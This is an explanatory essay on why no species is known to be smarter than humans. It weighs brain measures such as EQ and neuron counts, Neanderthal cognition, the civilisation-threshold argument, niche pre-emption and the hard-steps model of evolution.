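# Why no species is known to be more intelligent than humans, and whether this limits what proteins and DNA could build

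## What the fact is and what could explain it

As far as anyone knows, humans (*Homo sapiens*) are the most intelligent species that has ever lived on Earth. No other living animal writes, does mathematics or builds machines, and no fossil or artefact suggests that an extinct animal did these things better. There are four main possible explanations. Too little time may have passed since humans became able to build a civilisation. Other lineages may have had bad luck. Natural selection may have stopped favouring more intelligence because its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. Or human brains may already be close to the best that can be built from proteins using instructions in DNA.

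If brains are near a physical limit, nothing that evolves from living matter could think much better than a human does. If one of the other three explanations is right, the absence of a smarter species is little evidence of what is possible. But the fact itself is less certain than it sounds, because it depends on what we mean by "more intelligent" and "known".

### Comparing minds across species

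Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve new problems across many kinds of task. The term refers to an individual's ability unless a group is named, because a beehive or a university can solve problems that no single member could.

Comparing this ability between species is hard because animals differ in their senses, their limbs and what they will do for a reward. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016) that each species has the cognition its way of life requires, and that tests on human terms mostly measure likeness to humans. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of crows, hides thousands of seeds in autumn and finds most of them months later, which few people could do. Some go further and hold that "more intelligent" means nothing outside a particular context. That seems right for single skills,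 but less so when intelligence is defined by breadth, because humans cope in places their evolution did not prepare them for, such as the deep sea and low Earth orbit. Ranking humans above crows and dolphins is therefore much easier to defend than ranking those two against each other, which may well be meaningless.

It is harder to say how much more intelligent humans are than other animals. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that language confounds the comparison. People reach space because they inherit and exchange knowledge. A human without language could not get there either, and nobody knows what orangutans with language would eventually manage. The post suggests that humans are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. That figure has no unit, but the underlying point holds that we can't judge how much more intelligent one human is than one chimpanzee by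 comparing a city with a chimpanzee's nest.

Chimpanzees have seemed to outperform people on at least one laboratory task. In a 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University, numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen and turned into blank squares after as little as 210 milliseconds. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu did this more accurately than human adults. Matsuzawa suggested that human ancestors lost this kind of snapshot memory as brain capacity shifted to language.

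Critics replied that Ayumu had simply practised more. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson gave two students 6,000 practice trials at a slower speed, and the students then scored 94 and 96 percent with five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, better than any chimpanzee on record. Chimpanzees may still have an advantage when there are many items to take in at a glance. They have reportedly reached 80 percent with eight numerals, while the best player in a later human experiment reached that score with only six, though that player had practised far less than Ayumu. Any such advantage would be narrow, since chimpanzees in the same laboratory did worse than people at imitation and at several tasks with symbols.

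The physicist David Deutsch objects to the question for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers". Just as a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, he holds that a mind that can create explanations at all can in principle reach every explanation there is. Another species might think faster or hold more in mind, but it could not understand anything that humans could never understand. If he is right, there is no higher kind of mind for evolution to reach, so none is missing.

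That argument depends on the words "in principle", because people have one lifetime each and can keep only a few things in mind at once. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* wrote that language might let a mind represent anything, but its intelligence would still depend on speed and memory. An animal that grasped in an afternoon what takes a human ten years would count as more intelligent under the definition above, even if Deutsch is right about universality.

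### Brain mass, encephalization and neurons

Researchers can't give a whale an exam, so they compare anatomy instead. Human brains are far from the largest. A sperm whale's brain weighs up to 8 kilograms, according to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, compared with about 1.3 kilograms for a human's. But size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* notes that the cow is no smarter. A larger body gives the brain more skin and muscle to manage.

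The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an attempt to correct for this. It divides an animal's actual brain mass by the brain mass typical of a mammal of its size. In the version that the psychologist Harry Jerison made standard, with both masses in grams:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

For a 70-kilogram person, 70,000 to the power of two thirds is about 1,700, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of about 204 grams. A real brain of 1,460 grams therefore has an EQ of about 7.2. For a five-tonne elephant, the same formula gives about 3,500 grams, but the real brain weighs 4,600, so the EQ is 1.3. Humans rank first by EQ, followed by several dolphins, including the bottlenose at a little over 5. Ravens are level with chimpanzees at about 2.5.

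EQ matches animals' abilities less well further down the list. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) points out that an EQ of 1.3 puts the elephant with the walrus, the camel and the squirrel, which does not fit how elephants behave. Capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes are more flexible thinkers. A person's EQ also falls when they gain weight.

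Herculano-Houzel's group prefers to count neurons, especially those in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of reasoning and planning. They dissolve brain tissue into an even mixture of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, and count samples under a microscope. The elephant they examined had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons.

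| Species | Brain mass (g) | EQ | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 7.2 | 16.3 |
| Gorilla | 574 | 1.4 | 8–9 (estimate) |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 2.2–2.5 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,900 | 2.4 | 37.2, or about 3 |

Birds do well by this measure. A macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams, but it has roughly as many neurons in the corresponding part as a rhesus monkey's, because bird neurons are small and tightly packed.

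The last row of the table is difficult to reconcile with the idea that neuron number explains human intelligence. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the bulk of the cortex. They used stereology, which means counting cells in small sample frames on thin slices and scaling up to the whole structure. Their estimate is about twice the human figure, and they concluded that neuron number cannot explain human cognitive superiority.

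Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, tested that method on a species for which stereology had given 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Dissolving the tissue gave 3.2 billion. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling in the earlier study, which counted at most 215 neurons per brain, from about a dozen slices out of more than 3,000, using frames so small that many probably contained no neurons. The two methods roughly agree on the number of non-neuronal cells, which are far more common, as expected if the problem was in sampling the rarer cells. Mortensen's team counted similarly few neurons, an average of 198 per animal.

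This is a good argument, though it rests on half the brain of one minke whale. The figure of about 3 billion for pilot whales is a prediction from the brains of related land mammals, and the group that made it has long argued that neuron counts are the best guide to intelligence. Still, the lower figure seems more likely.

Even a correct neuron count may not measure intelligence very well. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that three research teams got averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons in humans, and that individuals within each sample differed by 100 percent or more. Even in primates, the evidence that raw counts predict cognition is ambiguous, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. The evidence within species is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains seem to perform better, but laboratory mice with more neurons do not. Neurons also differ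 between species. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues note that minke whale neurons branch less and have fewer contact points than giraffe neurons, and may use part of their energy to make heat.

The reasoning behind these measures is also circular. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues say that EQ gained its reputation because it singled out humans. Researchers dropped brain mass because whales ranked first, and much of the appeal of counting cortical neurons is that whales apparently don't rank first on that measure. So none of these measures can independently prove that humans are the most intelligent species, and the evidence for that claim is behavioural.

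### What "known" hides

Intelligence is hard to judge in an extinct species because nobody can observe its behaviour. The obvious case is the Neanderthals, who lived across Eurasia until about 40,000 years ago. Their brains were on average slightly larger than those of living people, but it is unclear whether they thought as well.

Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, suggested that a relatively larger cerebellum helped *Homo sapiens* to replace the Neanderthals. They averaged brain scans of 1,185 living people into a single brain, then used a computer to reshape it to fit the inside of four Neanderthal skulls and four skulls of early *Homo sapiens*. Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the cerebellum was 12.7 percent of the volume of the cerebrum (the large upper part of the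 brain) in Neanderthals and 13.5 percent in early *Homo sapiens*. Among living people, those with a relatively larger cerebellum did somewhat better on tests of attention, language and memory.

Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, measured such differences among people alive today by applying the same kind of mapping to brain scans from one American and one Chinese sample. In 9 of 13 brain regions, the two samples differed more from each other than Neanderthals reportedly did from the *Homo sapiens* of their time. Researchers do not generally regard differences between living populations as evolutionarily significant. Taken at face value, the Neanderthal differences predict a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. With a gap of that size, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore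 a random member of the other group about 54% of the time.

Naomichi Ogihara, a member of the 2018 team, told Cottier (2026, *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*) that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. Schoenemann's team, however, argues that the Neanderthals disappeared too soon after *Homo sapiens* arrived for such a small difference to have clearly mattered (quoted in Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*). They think the Neanderthals were more likely absorbed through interbreeding with a much larger population. Neanderthal DNA makes up a little under 2 percent of the DNA of living Europeans and Asians, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?*

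The 2026 result refutes the claim that Neanderthal skulls reveal an inferior mind, but it is weaker evidence that the two species' minds were equal. The volume of a brain region predicts test scores only weakly in living people, so the predicted gap would be small for almost any skull. The method also starts from a living human brain and reshapes it to fit a Neanderthal skull, so it cannot reveal wiring that no living human has. Neanderthals may have been slightly less intelligent than *Homo sapiens* or slightly more, and we can't tell which from their bones.

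An intelligent species might also have lived much further back and left no trace that anyone has found. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank considered whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that existed many millions of years ago. They probably couldn't detect it from its ruins, because cities cover less than 1 percent of the planet's surface and hardly any land surface older than a few million years is still exposed. Very few living things fossilise, either. Geologists would have a better chance of finding a thin layer of sediment with unusual chemistry, such as a shift in carbon isotopes from burning fossil fuel, nitrogen from fertiliser, plastics, and perhaps long-lived plutonium. Some of these signals resemble natural ones, such as those from the burst of warming about 56 million years ago. Schmidt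 and Frank doubt that any such civilisation existed.

All of those traces require industry, though. A species more intelligent than humans that lived as dolphins do, with no fire and nothing to build with, would leave bones at best. We could estimate its brain volume from a skull, but whales show that brain volume is a bad guide to intelligence. The record supports a narrower claim than the usual one: no other species has shown general problem-solving at the human level, and none appears to have built an industrial civilisation.

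### Four explanations

One possible explanation is that too little time has passed since humans crossed the civilisation threshold, the lowest intelligence at which a species can start a technological civilisation. Humans began farming only about 12,000 years ago, which is hundreds of generations but very little time for species to evolve. The first species to cross the threshold would find no species more intelligent than itself so soon afterwards, however much higher intelligence could go. This explanation predicts that humans are not far above the threshold.

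The second possible explanation is chance. Human intelligence may have needed several unlikely things to happen in one lineage, and other clever lineages may each have lacked one of them. For example, octopuses have dexterous arms but usually live only a year or two, and dolphins have long lives and rich societies but no hands. If this explanation is right, we would expect to find the necessary traits spread across different animals, but all of them together in only one lineage.

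The third explanation is that selection stopped increasing intelligence. The human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. If the drawbacks of a little more intelligence outweigh its benefits, smarter individuals leave fewer descendants. This explanation predicts that selection should be keeping intelligence steady or even lowering it.

The last explanation is that brains have run into limits. Signals take time to cross a brain, small nerve fibres are noisy, and mutations damage the genes that build it. If so, the parts of the brain should already work close to what physics and chemistry permit. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubted brains face any hard limit comparable to the speed of light and thought diminishing returns more likely.

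### Optimum, design limit and hard limit

Laughlin's answer shows how easily explanations based on selection can be confused with those based on limits. Physics can make each gain in intelligence require more resources without ever making further gains impossible. "Limit" can mean several things here, and the body size of insects helps distinguish them.

A larger female fruit fly can lay more eggs, but to grow larger she has to feed for longer as a larva, in a rotting fruit that may dry out first. The fitness optimum is the size beyond which further growth would reduce her expected number of offspring. This optimum depends on the environment and would be larger if the fruit lasted longer, so it is not a limit set by the biology of flies.

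Insects seem to have a limit on body size. The heaviest living adults weigh less than 100 grams. One long-standing explanation is that the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen from an insect's body surface to its tissues work poorly in a large body. Dragonfly-like insects with 70-centimetre wingspans lived about 300 million years ago, when the air probably held more oxygen, though biologists still argue over whether oxygen was the reason for their size. If the tubes do set the limit, it is a design limit, meaning that no animal can exceed it while keeping the same body plan, but an animal with a different plan might.

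Animals with other body plans do grow larger than any insect. Coconut crabs, which also have jointed legs and an outer skeleton, carry oxygen in their blood and reach about 4 kilograms on land. Blue whales weigh well over 100 tonnes. Like beetles, they consist largely of proteins specified by DNA in the same genetic code. A hard limit on body size is one that no organism built from these materials could pass, whatever selection favoured, so it must lie above the size of a blue whale. Someone who had seen only insects and took their maximum size for the hard limit would underestimate it by a factor of more than a million.

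Human intelligence could be at any of these levels, or below all of them and still rising. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert told Scientific American that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, like building a battleship out of modified airplane parts. If that constraint is what limits brains, humans are near a design limit, and a different arrangement of the same proteins might do better. If humans are instead at a fitness optimum, food that was easier to get or a greater advantage from intelligence could be enough to start intelligence rising again, without a new arrangement.

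## The first species to build a civilisation would find none smarter

The civilisation threshold argument is that no species is smarter than humans because too little time has passed for one to evolve since humans became intelligent enough to build a civilisation. The argument depends on intelligence evolving slowly and civilisation developing quickly.

### Slow evolution, fast civilisation

Technically Exists' short blog essay *How intelligent are we?* makes this argument. The brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve into brains like a chimpanzee's. Human brains took only about 5 million more and needed only minor changes in structure. The essay argues from this that intelligence was rising gradually, with no particular reason to stop where it is now. Once people could start a civilisation, their way of life changed too quickly for evolution to make them much more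 intelligent. Whoever first asks why nobody is smarter will therefore be only a little above the level of intelligence needed to start a civilisation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this conclusion its best-known wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*), and that they fill this niche because they got there first, not because they are especially well adapted to it.

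Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, had already made a similar point in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He called *Homo sapiens* a "first mover" and argued that chimpanzees are very close to humans in evolutionary terms, but humans have all the technology because they reached it slightly earlier.

Bostrom's claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's. Humans could have been the first species to build a civilisation even if they had evolved far more intelligence than it required before they started. To conclude that they are close to the minimum, we also have to assume that intelligence rose gradually and that civilisation began soon after it became possible.

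Civilisation can develop quickly because people pass on what they learn. A useful idea can cross a continent in one lifetime, whereas a useful gene spreads only from parents to children. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky quotes the economist Robin Hanson's dates for the great accelerations in history: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million, farming 10,000 and industry 200 years ago. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a sceptic argues that animals will never design a complex machine because they have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing so. That conclusion would have seemed reasonable until very recently.

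The argument also involves an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate this with two scenarios. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it needs so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either scenario, members of every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Similarly, only a species above some level of intelligence can ask why no other species is smarter.

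This effect guarantees that whoever asks the question is above the threshold, but they could be far above it. A species might still be asking a million years after it built a civilisation, when it had evolved a good deal further. Humans are close to the threshold only if they are asking early. The first farms appeared 12,000 years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution.

### What ten thousand years could add

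Brain volume gives a rough idea of how early it is. *Australopithecus*, an African relative of humans that walked upright, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's. The brain of *Homo sapiens* is about 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If we take the lower figure and assume that the increase took 2.5 million years, the average rate is:

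(1,350 − 450) ÷ 2,500 = 0.36 cubic centimetres per thousand years

At that rate, brains would have grown by about 4 cubic centimetres, less than a teaspoonful, in the ten thousand years since farming began. If the increase were spread over 3 million years instead, they would have grown by 3 cubic centimetres. For comparison, *No Country for Oldowan Men* gives a range of 1,200 to more than 1,500 cubic centimetres for modern human braincases.

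An extra four cubic centimetres of brain would make almost no difference to how well people think. Brain size correlates at about 0.3 with general intelligence, according to a 2005 analysis that Yudkowsky cites. The standard deviation of brain volume among living people is very roughly 100 cubic centimetres, so an extra 4 is about 0.04 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.012 standard deviations of intelligence, or about a fifth of an IQ point.

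However, the rate has varied a lot around this average. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* reports that brains began to grow faster about 113,000 years ago, while *Why did the human brain size evolve?* notes that they have shrunk in more recent times. Volume may also be the wrong thing to measure. Yudkowsky thinks that humans and chimpanzees differ mostly in how their brains process information. He argues that if simply scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain could have produced a human, evolution would have taken a much shorter route. Recent genetic change may also have been faster than we would infer from skulls.

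We can do a similar calculation without using volume. If humans gained their advantage over chimpanzees at a steady rate over 5 million years, the 12,000 years since farming began account for 0.24 percent of it. Even if evolution had been ten times faster during those years, their share would be only about 2 percent.

### How the first species can block a second

Twelve thousand years is also too short for another animal to have caught up. But even if human civilisation lasts for millions of years, humans could prevent a second intelligent species from evolving. Ecologists call this niche pre-emption, where an established species uses the food, space or other resources that a newcomer would need.

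*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) gives the example of bacteria, which have evolved ways of living on light at least twice. One group uses light more efficiently and the other uses its proteins more efficiently, so neither can drive the other out, but together they leave little opportunity for a newcomer. The paper also describes a more drastic process called "pulling up the ladder", in which a successful form of life destroys the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably began when the air contained no oxygen. Photosynthesis later added oxygen, which would stop life from beginning again in the same way.

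The paper suggests that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our relatives, and that *Homo sapiens* might then have driven the others to extinction. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals lasted somewhat longer. Only *Homo sapiens* was left by the time farming began.

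We would expect to see this if pre-emption happened, but it is weak evidence for pre-emption. Researchers still debate whether *Homo sapiens* caused the Neanderthals' extinction, and Schoenemann's team thinks interbreeding absorbed them. If humans did displace their relatives, they did so as hunter-gatherers, so pre-emption may begin well before a species has a civilisation.

Distant relatives also can't copy the advantage the way a company can imitate a rival's invention. Chimpanzees could not acquire a better brain by living near humans, because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, as a commenter points out in *How is this not a surface analogy?*

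If the first civilisation usually prevents a second, the absence of other intelligent species is weaker evidence that intelligence rarely evolves. Shulman and Bostrom note that most civilisations would then have no comparably intelligent neighbours, even if intelligence evolves easily. They add that this might not be so if most intelligent species could not handle objects well enough to develop technology.

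But pre-emption can't explain why no smarter species evolved before humans, even though dolphins and their relatives had large brains for millions of years before humans existed. The threshold argument partly explains this, because if an earlier species had started a lasting civilisation, its members would now be asking why no species is smarter than they are. It doesn't explain why no animal without hands is smarter than humans.

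### Why cities came so late

The most doubtful step in the threshold argument is the assumption that civilisation begins soon after a species becomes capable of it. Some human relatives had brains of roughly modern size long before anyone built a city. A Neanderthal who lived in France about 175,000 years ago had a brain of about 1,200 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and the average for 25 adult Neanderthals is 1,415. Early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had modern-looking faces about 300,000 years ago. If these people could think as well as we can, intelligence alone did not determine when civilisation began.

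Douglas Reay (2012) argued in *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that climate and food determined when civilisation began. A city needs a large and reliable supply of calories, in practice grain that keeps for several years. The Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf, had an unusual variety of wild grains and a long dry season that suited them. By 6000 BCE, people could store 80 tonnes of wheat for four years or more. According to Reay, this became possible when the climate stabilised at the end of the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago.

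Farming then began independently in several parts of the world, including Mexico, whose people had no contact with the Fertile Crescent. Probably people everywhere were already intelligent enough to farm, and a change in the global climate gave them the opportunity. They would have inherited this ability from common ancestors who lived tens of thousands of years earlier. It is hard to believe that so many separate populations instead evolved past a threshold of intelligence within a few thousand years of each other.

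But archaeologists have found no sign of farming from an earlier warm period, which lasted from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. Reay argues that people could not yet settle in the Fertile Crescent because they depended on fish from African lakes and rivers for docosahexaenoic acid, a fat that growing brains need. In his account, a gene that appeared about 80,000 years ago let people make this fat from a wider range of foods.

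This explanation has problems. *Homo sapiens* fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel are around 100,000 years old, so some people had reached the area before the gene is supposed to have appeared. A commenter also objected that a gene that helps badly fed children build their brains is itself a gene for intelligence. If Reay is right about what the gene did, it may have helped people become intelligent enough to build a civilisation.

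Brains may also have changed in ways other than in volume. The people at Jebel Irhoud had long, low braincases, while living people have rounded ones. The change in shape might reflect a different organisation of the brain, but we don't know whether it made anyone more intelligent.

People may also have had the ability but not yet enough knowledge. A commenter on Reay's post suggested that each discovery makes the next one more likely. In a simple model of this, the chance of a discovery in any century is C × (1 + n), where n is the number of discoveries so far and C depends on intelligence. If C is 0.001, the first discovery takes 100,000 years on average, while the hundredth takes only 1,000. Doubling C halves every waiting time.

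The numbers are invented, but the model shows how a species could have enough intelligence for a very long time before much happened. A less intelligent species might also start a civilisation if it had more time and didn't lose what it had already learned. The threshold therefore depends partly on how much time we allow.

### How far above the threshold humans could be

A long delay weakens Bostrom's conclusion less than we might expect. Suppose people were already capable of civilisation 130,000 years ago and lacked only the right conditions. At the average rate of growth, their brains would have gained about 47 cubic centimetres since then, or roughly 2 IQ points by the earlier calculation. If they were capable 300,000 years ago, the gain would be about 5 points. These figures are crude, and they would be too low if changes in brain organisation mattered more than changes in size. But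 even 300,000 years is only 6 percent of the time it took chimpanzee-like brains to evolve into human ones.

Nutrition could make a bigger difference than genes over this period. The LessWrong commenter gwern replied to Reay's post that people's actual intelligence matters, rather than what their genes would have allowed. He estimated that iodine and iron deficiency alone can lower IQ by 15 points. Well-fed people today may therefore be further above the threshold than their genes alone would put them. Better food is a less convincing explanation for the start of farming, since skeletons suggest that early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them.

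Another commenter saw evidence for the threshold argument in the slow start of civilisation. Even after the climate improved, at least four thousand years passed before the first cities. He wrote that he would have been readier to believe humans had intelligence to spare if cities had followed within a century or so. We would expect this delay from a species barely capable of civilisation, but also from one that had to wait for crops to improve, populations to grow and knowledge to accumulate. The delay is therefore only weak evidence that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

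### What would count against the argument

The argument might fail if human intelligence had arrived in one large jump, because a species that jumped could land far above the intelligence needed to build a civilisation. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* holds that language produced a sudden break between human intelligence and that of other primates, and that natural selection cannot raise intelligence any further because it cannot act on differences in linguistic intelligence.

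Language may well have suddenly changed what people could do together, even if underlying abilities such as memory and planning didn't jump at the same time. Hominin brains grew gradually over more than 2 million years, which suggests that at least part of the change was slow. Even if selection could no longer raise intelligence, that would explain why evolution stopped without showing that a more intelligent brain was impossible.

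A long plateau would be a more serious problem. If intelligence had stopped rising several hundred thousand years before farming, Bostrom could still be right that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilisation, but lack of time would no longer explain why they had not become smarter. The cause would have to be a fitness optimum, a lack of useful mutations or a limit on brains, and another million years would make no difference unless something else changed.

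The timing explanation therefore predicts that selection was still raising intelligence when people began to farm, or had stopped only shortly before. Skulls can't settle this, because brain organisation can change while volume stays the same or falls. Gene variants that affect thinking would be better evidence. The explanation would be supported if variants that improve thinking were becoming more common in the last few hundred thousand years, and weakened if there was a long period without such a trend.

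## Chance and the lineages that did not get this far

Vertebrates have lived on land for about 340 million years, but the brains of human ancestors began to grow unusually large only in the last few million. Other lineages therefore had plenty of time to become as intelligent as humans, or more so. Bad luck may explain why none did.

Bad luck could mean that high intelligence requires events so improbable that almost no lineage on any planet ever evolves it. It could also mean that many lineages had a fair chance and happened to miss it, perhaps because they had the wrong limbs or lived in the wrong place. If evolution started again from the first animals, human-level intelligence would almost certainly not appear in the first case, but it probably would in the second, though in a different animal.

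### The hard-steps argument

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter made the best-known case for improbable events, starting from a coincidence. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about 1 billion more, according to *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. These periods could have differed enormously, because the speed of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star.

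Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it usually took much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long, that would be an unexplained coincidence. He therefore preferred the third possibility, that it usually takes far longer, which would mean that most planets with life never produce intelligent life. Carter concluded that human evolution had included one or two "hard steps", transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

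If *n* hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. With four steps, a planet is 2^4 = 16 times as likely to have completed them by the end of its habitable period as by the halfway point, so the rare successes tend to come late. If the habitable period lasts *L* years, the average time left after the last step is:

time left = *L* ÷ (*n* + 1)

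If a planet is habitable for 5.2 billion years, one hard step would leave an average of 2.6 billion habitable years, and four would leave 1.04 billion, close to what Earth has left. Carter first proposed fewer steps because he thought Earth had several billion years left. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists later estimates, most of them between four and six steps, though as many as twelve would still fit.

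The formula doesn't identify which steps were hard. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. If all the hard steps came before the first animal, any animal lineage might have become intelligent fairly easily. In that case, Carter could be right that intelligence is rare in the universe, but his argument wouldn't explain why dolphins are less intelligent than humans.

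Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable the transitions were. They gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from a few minutes up to 10^10 billion years. They then added the dates when life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence appeared, and corrected for observers existing only on planets where all four appeared. Their starting assumptions gave an 18 percent probability that Earth had a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time, and including the dates reduced this to 0.03 percent.

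That result depends heavily on the longest waiting time they allowed, which they admit is arbitrary. Once a step is very improbable, the dates can't show whether it is a thousand or a billion times more improbable still. People also disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The view that it is evidence is called the "self-indication assumption" in philosophy, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that adopting it would undermine their conclusion.

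We can also apply the timing argument to the last step alone, from a clever animal to a human. If that step was hard and happened anyway, it was about equally likely to happen at any time while Earth remained habitable. Suppose animals as clever as monkeys or dolphins have existed for 50 million years, and Earth has a billion habitable years left. The chance that a hard step would fall within the first 50 million of those 1,050 million years is about 5 percent, which suggests that the last step was not extremely hard. If we start counting from the first land vertebrates instead, the chance is about 25 percent, which is much weaker evidence.

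### Did humans need so much luck?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues, offers a different explanation for why humans appeared so late. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88 percent. Earth's air did not reliably have this much oxygen until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of the planet's history was over. Humans may have appeared late because they could not have survived before then.

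Snyder-Beattie's team had tested a similar idea. In one version of their model, land vertebrates could evolve only after oxygen rose, and intelligence only after land vertebrates. This made fast transitions much more plausible, but the model still put more than 60 percent of the probability on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. A lack of oxygen can explain why nothing like a human lived a billion years ago, but not why no dinosaur became as intelligent as a human.

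Mills and colleagues also question whether an event that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. The first success may have shut out later ones, or other successes may have left no trace. For example, plants have chloroplasts because an ancient cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of only three such amoeba species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out before the first large animals appeared, nobody would know it had existed.

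Human-level intelligence is less likely to have disappeared in this way, because it is far more recent than the other candidate steps and stone tools last well. Neanderthals and other close human relatives are the best candidates for a second case, but they inherited large brains from the same ancestors as *Homo sapiens*. They show that more than one species had human-like intelligence, but not that it could evolve from scratch a second time.

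### Clever animals on distant branches

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about apes in a forum post, *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*. Great apes make tools, understand simple analogies and can learn some signs, and *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) puts the highest level of intelligence they normally reach at about that of a child of three and a half. But any intelligent species would expect its close relatives to be intelligent too, so to learn how easily intelligence evolves, we need to study animals whose last common ancestor with us was not very bright.

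Dolphins are a better example, because their last common ancestor with humans was a small mammal that lived about 85 million years ago. The octopus is better still, because its last common ancestor with humans lived about 600 million years ago and was probably less than a centimetre long, with the simplest possible brain. Armstrong argues that if octopuses could evolve from such a creature, reaching octopus intelligence can't be very hard. He thinks the dolphin's early ancestor was probably less intelligent than a modern octopus, so getting from that ancestor to a dolphin can't be very hard either. He leaves open how hard it is to get from a dolphin to a human.

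This argument puts octopuses and dolphins on a single scale of intelligence, which may not be meaningful. Even without that scale, we can see that flexible problem-solving has evolved more than once. Crows also solve problems flexibly, although their last common ancestor with humans lived about 310 million years ago and their brains are built very differently from an ape's.

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver (2007) disagrees with the view that there is a general evolutionary trend towards human intelligence. In *Paleontological Tests*, he calls this view the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which other apes take over once human civilisation collapses. He compares human brains with elephants' noses. The further back we trace the elephant's ancestors, the shorter their noses get, but this doesn't mean that evolution favours long noses. We would find a similar trend for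 any extreme trait, because we chose the trait for being extreme. After splitting from the human line, most lineages kept roughly the same brain size relative to their bodies.

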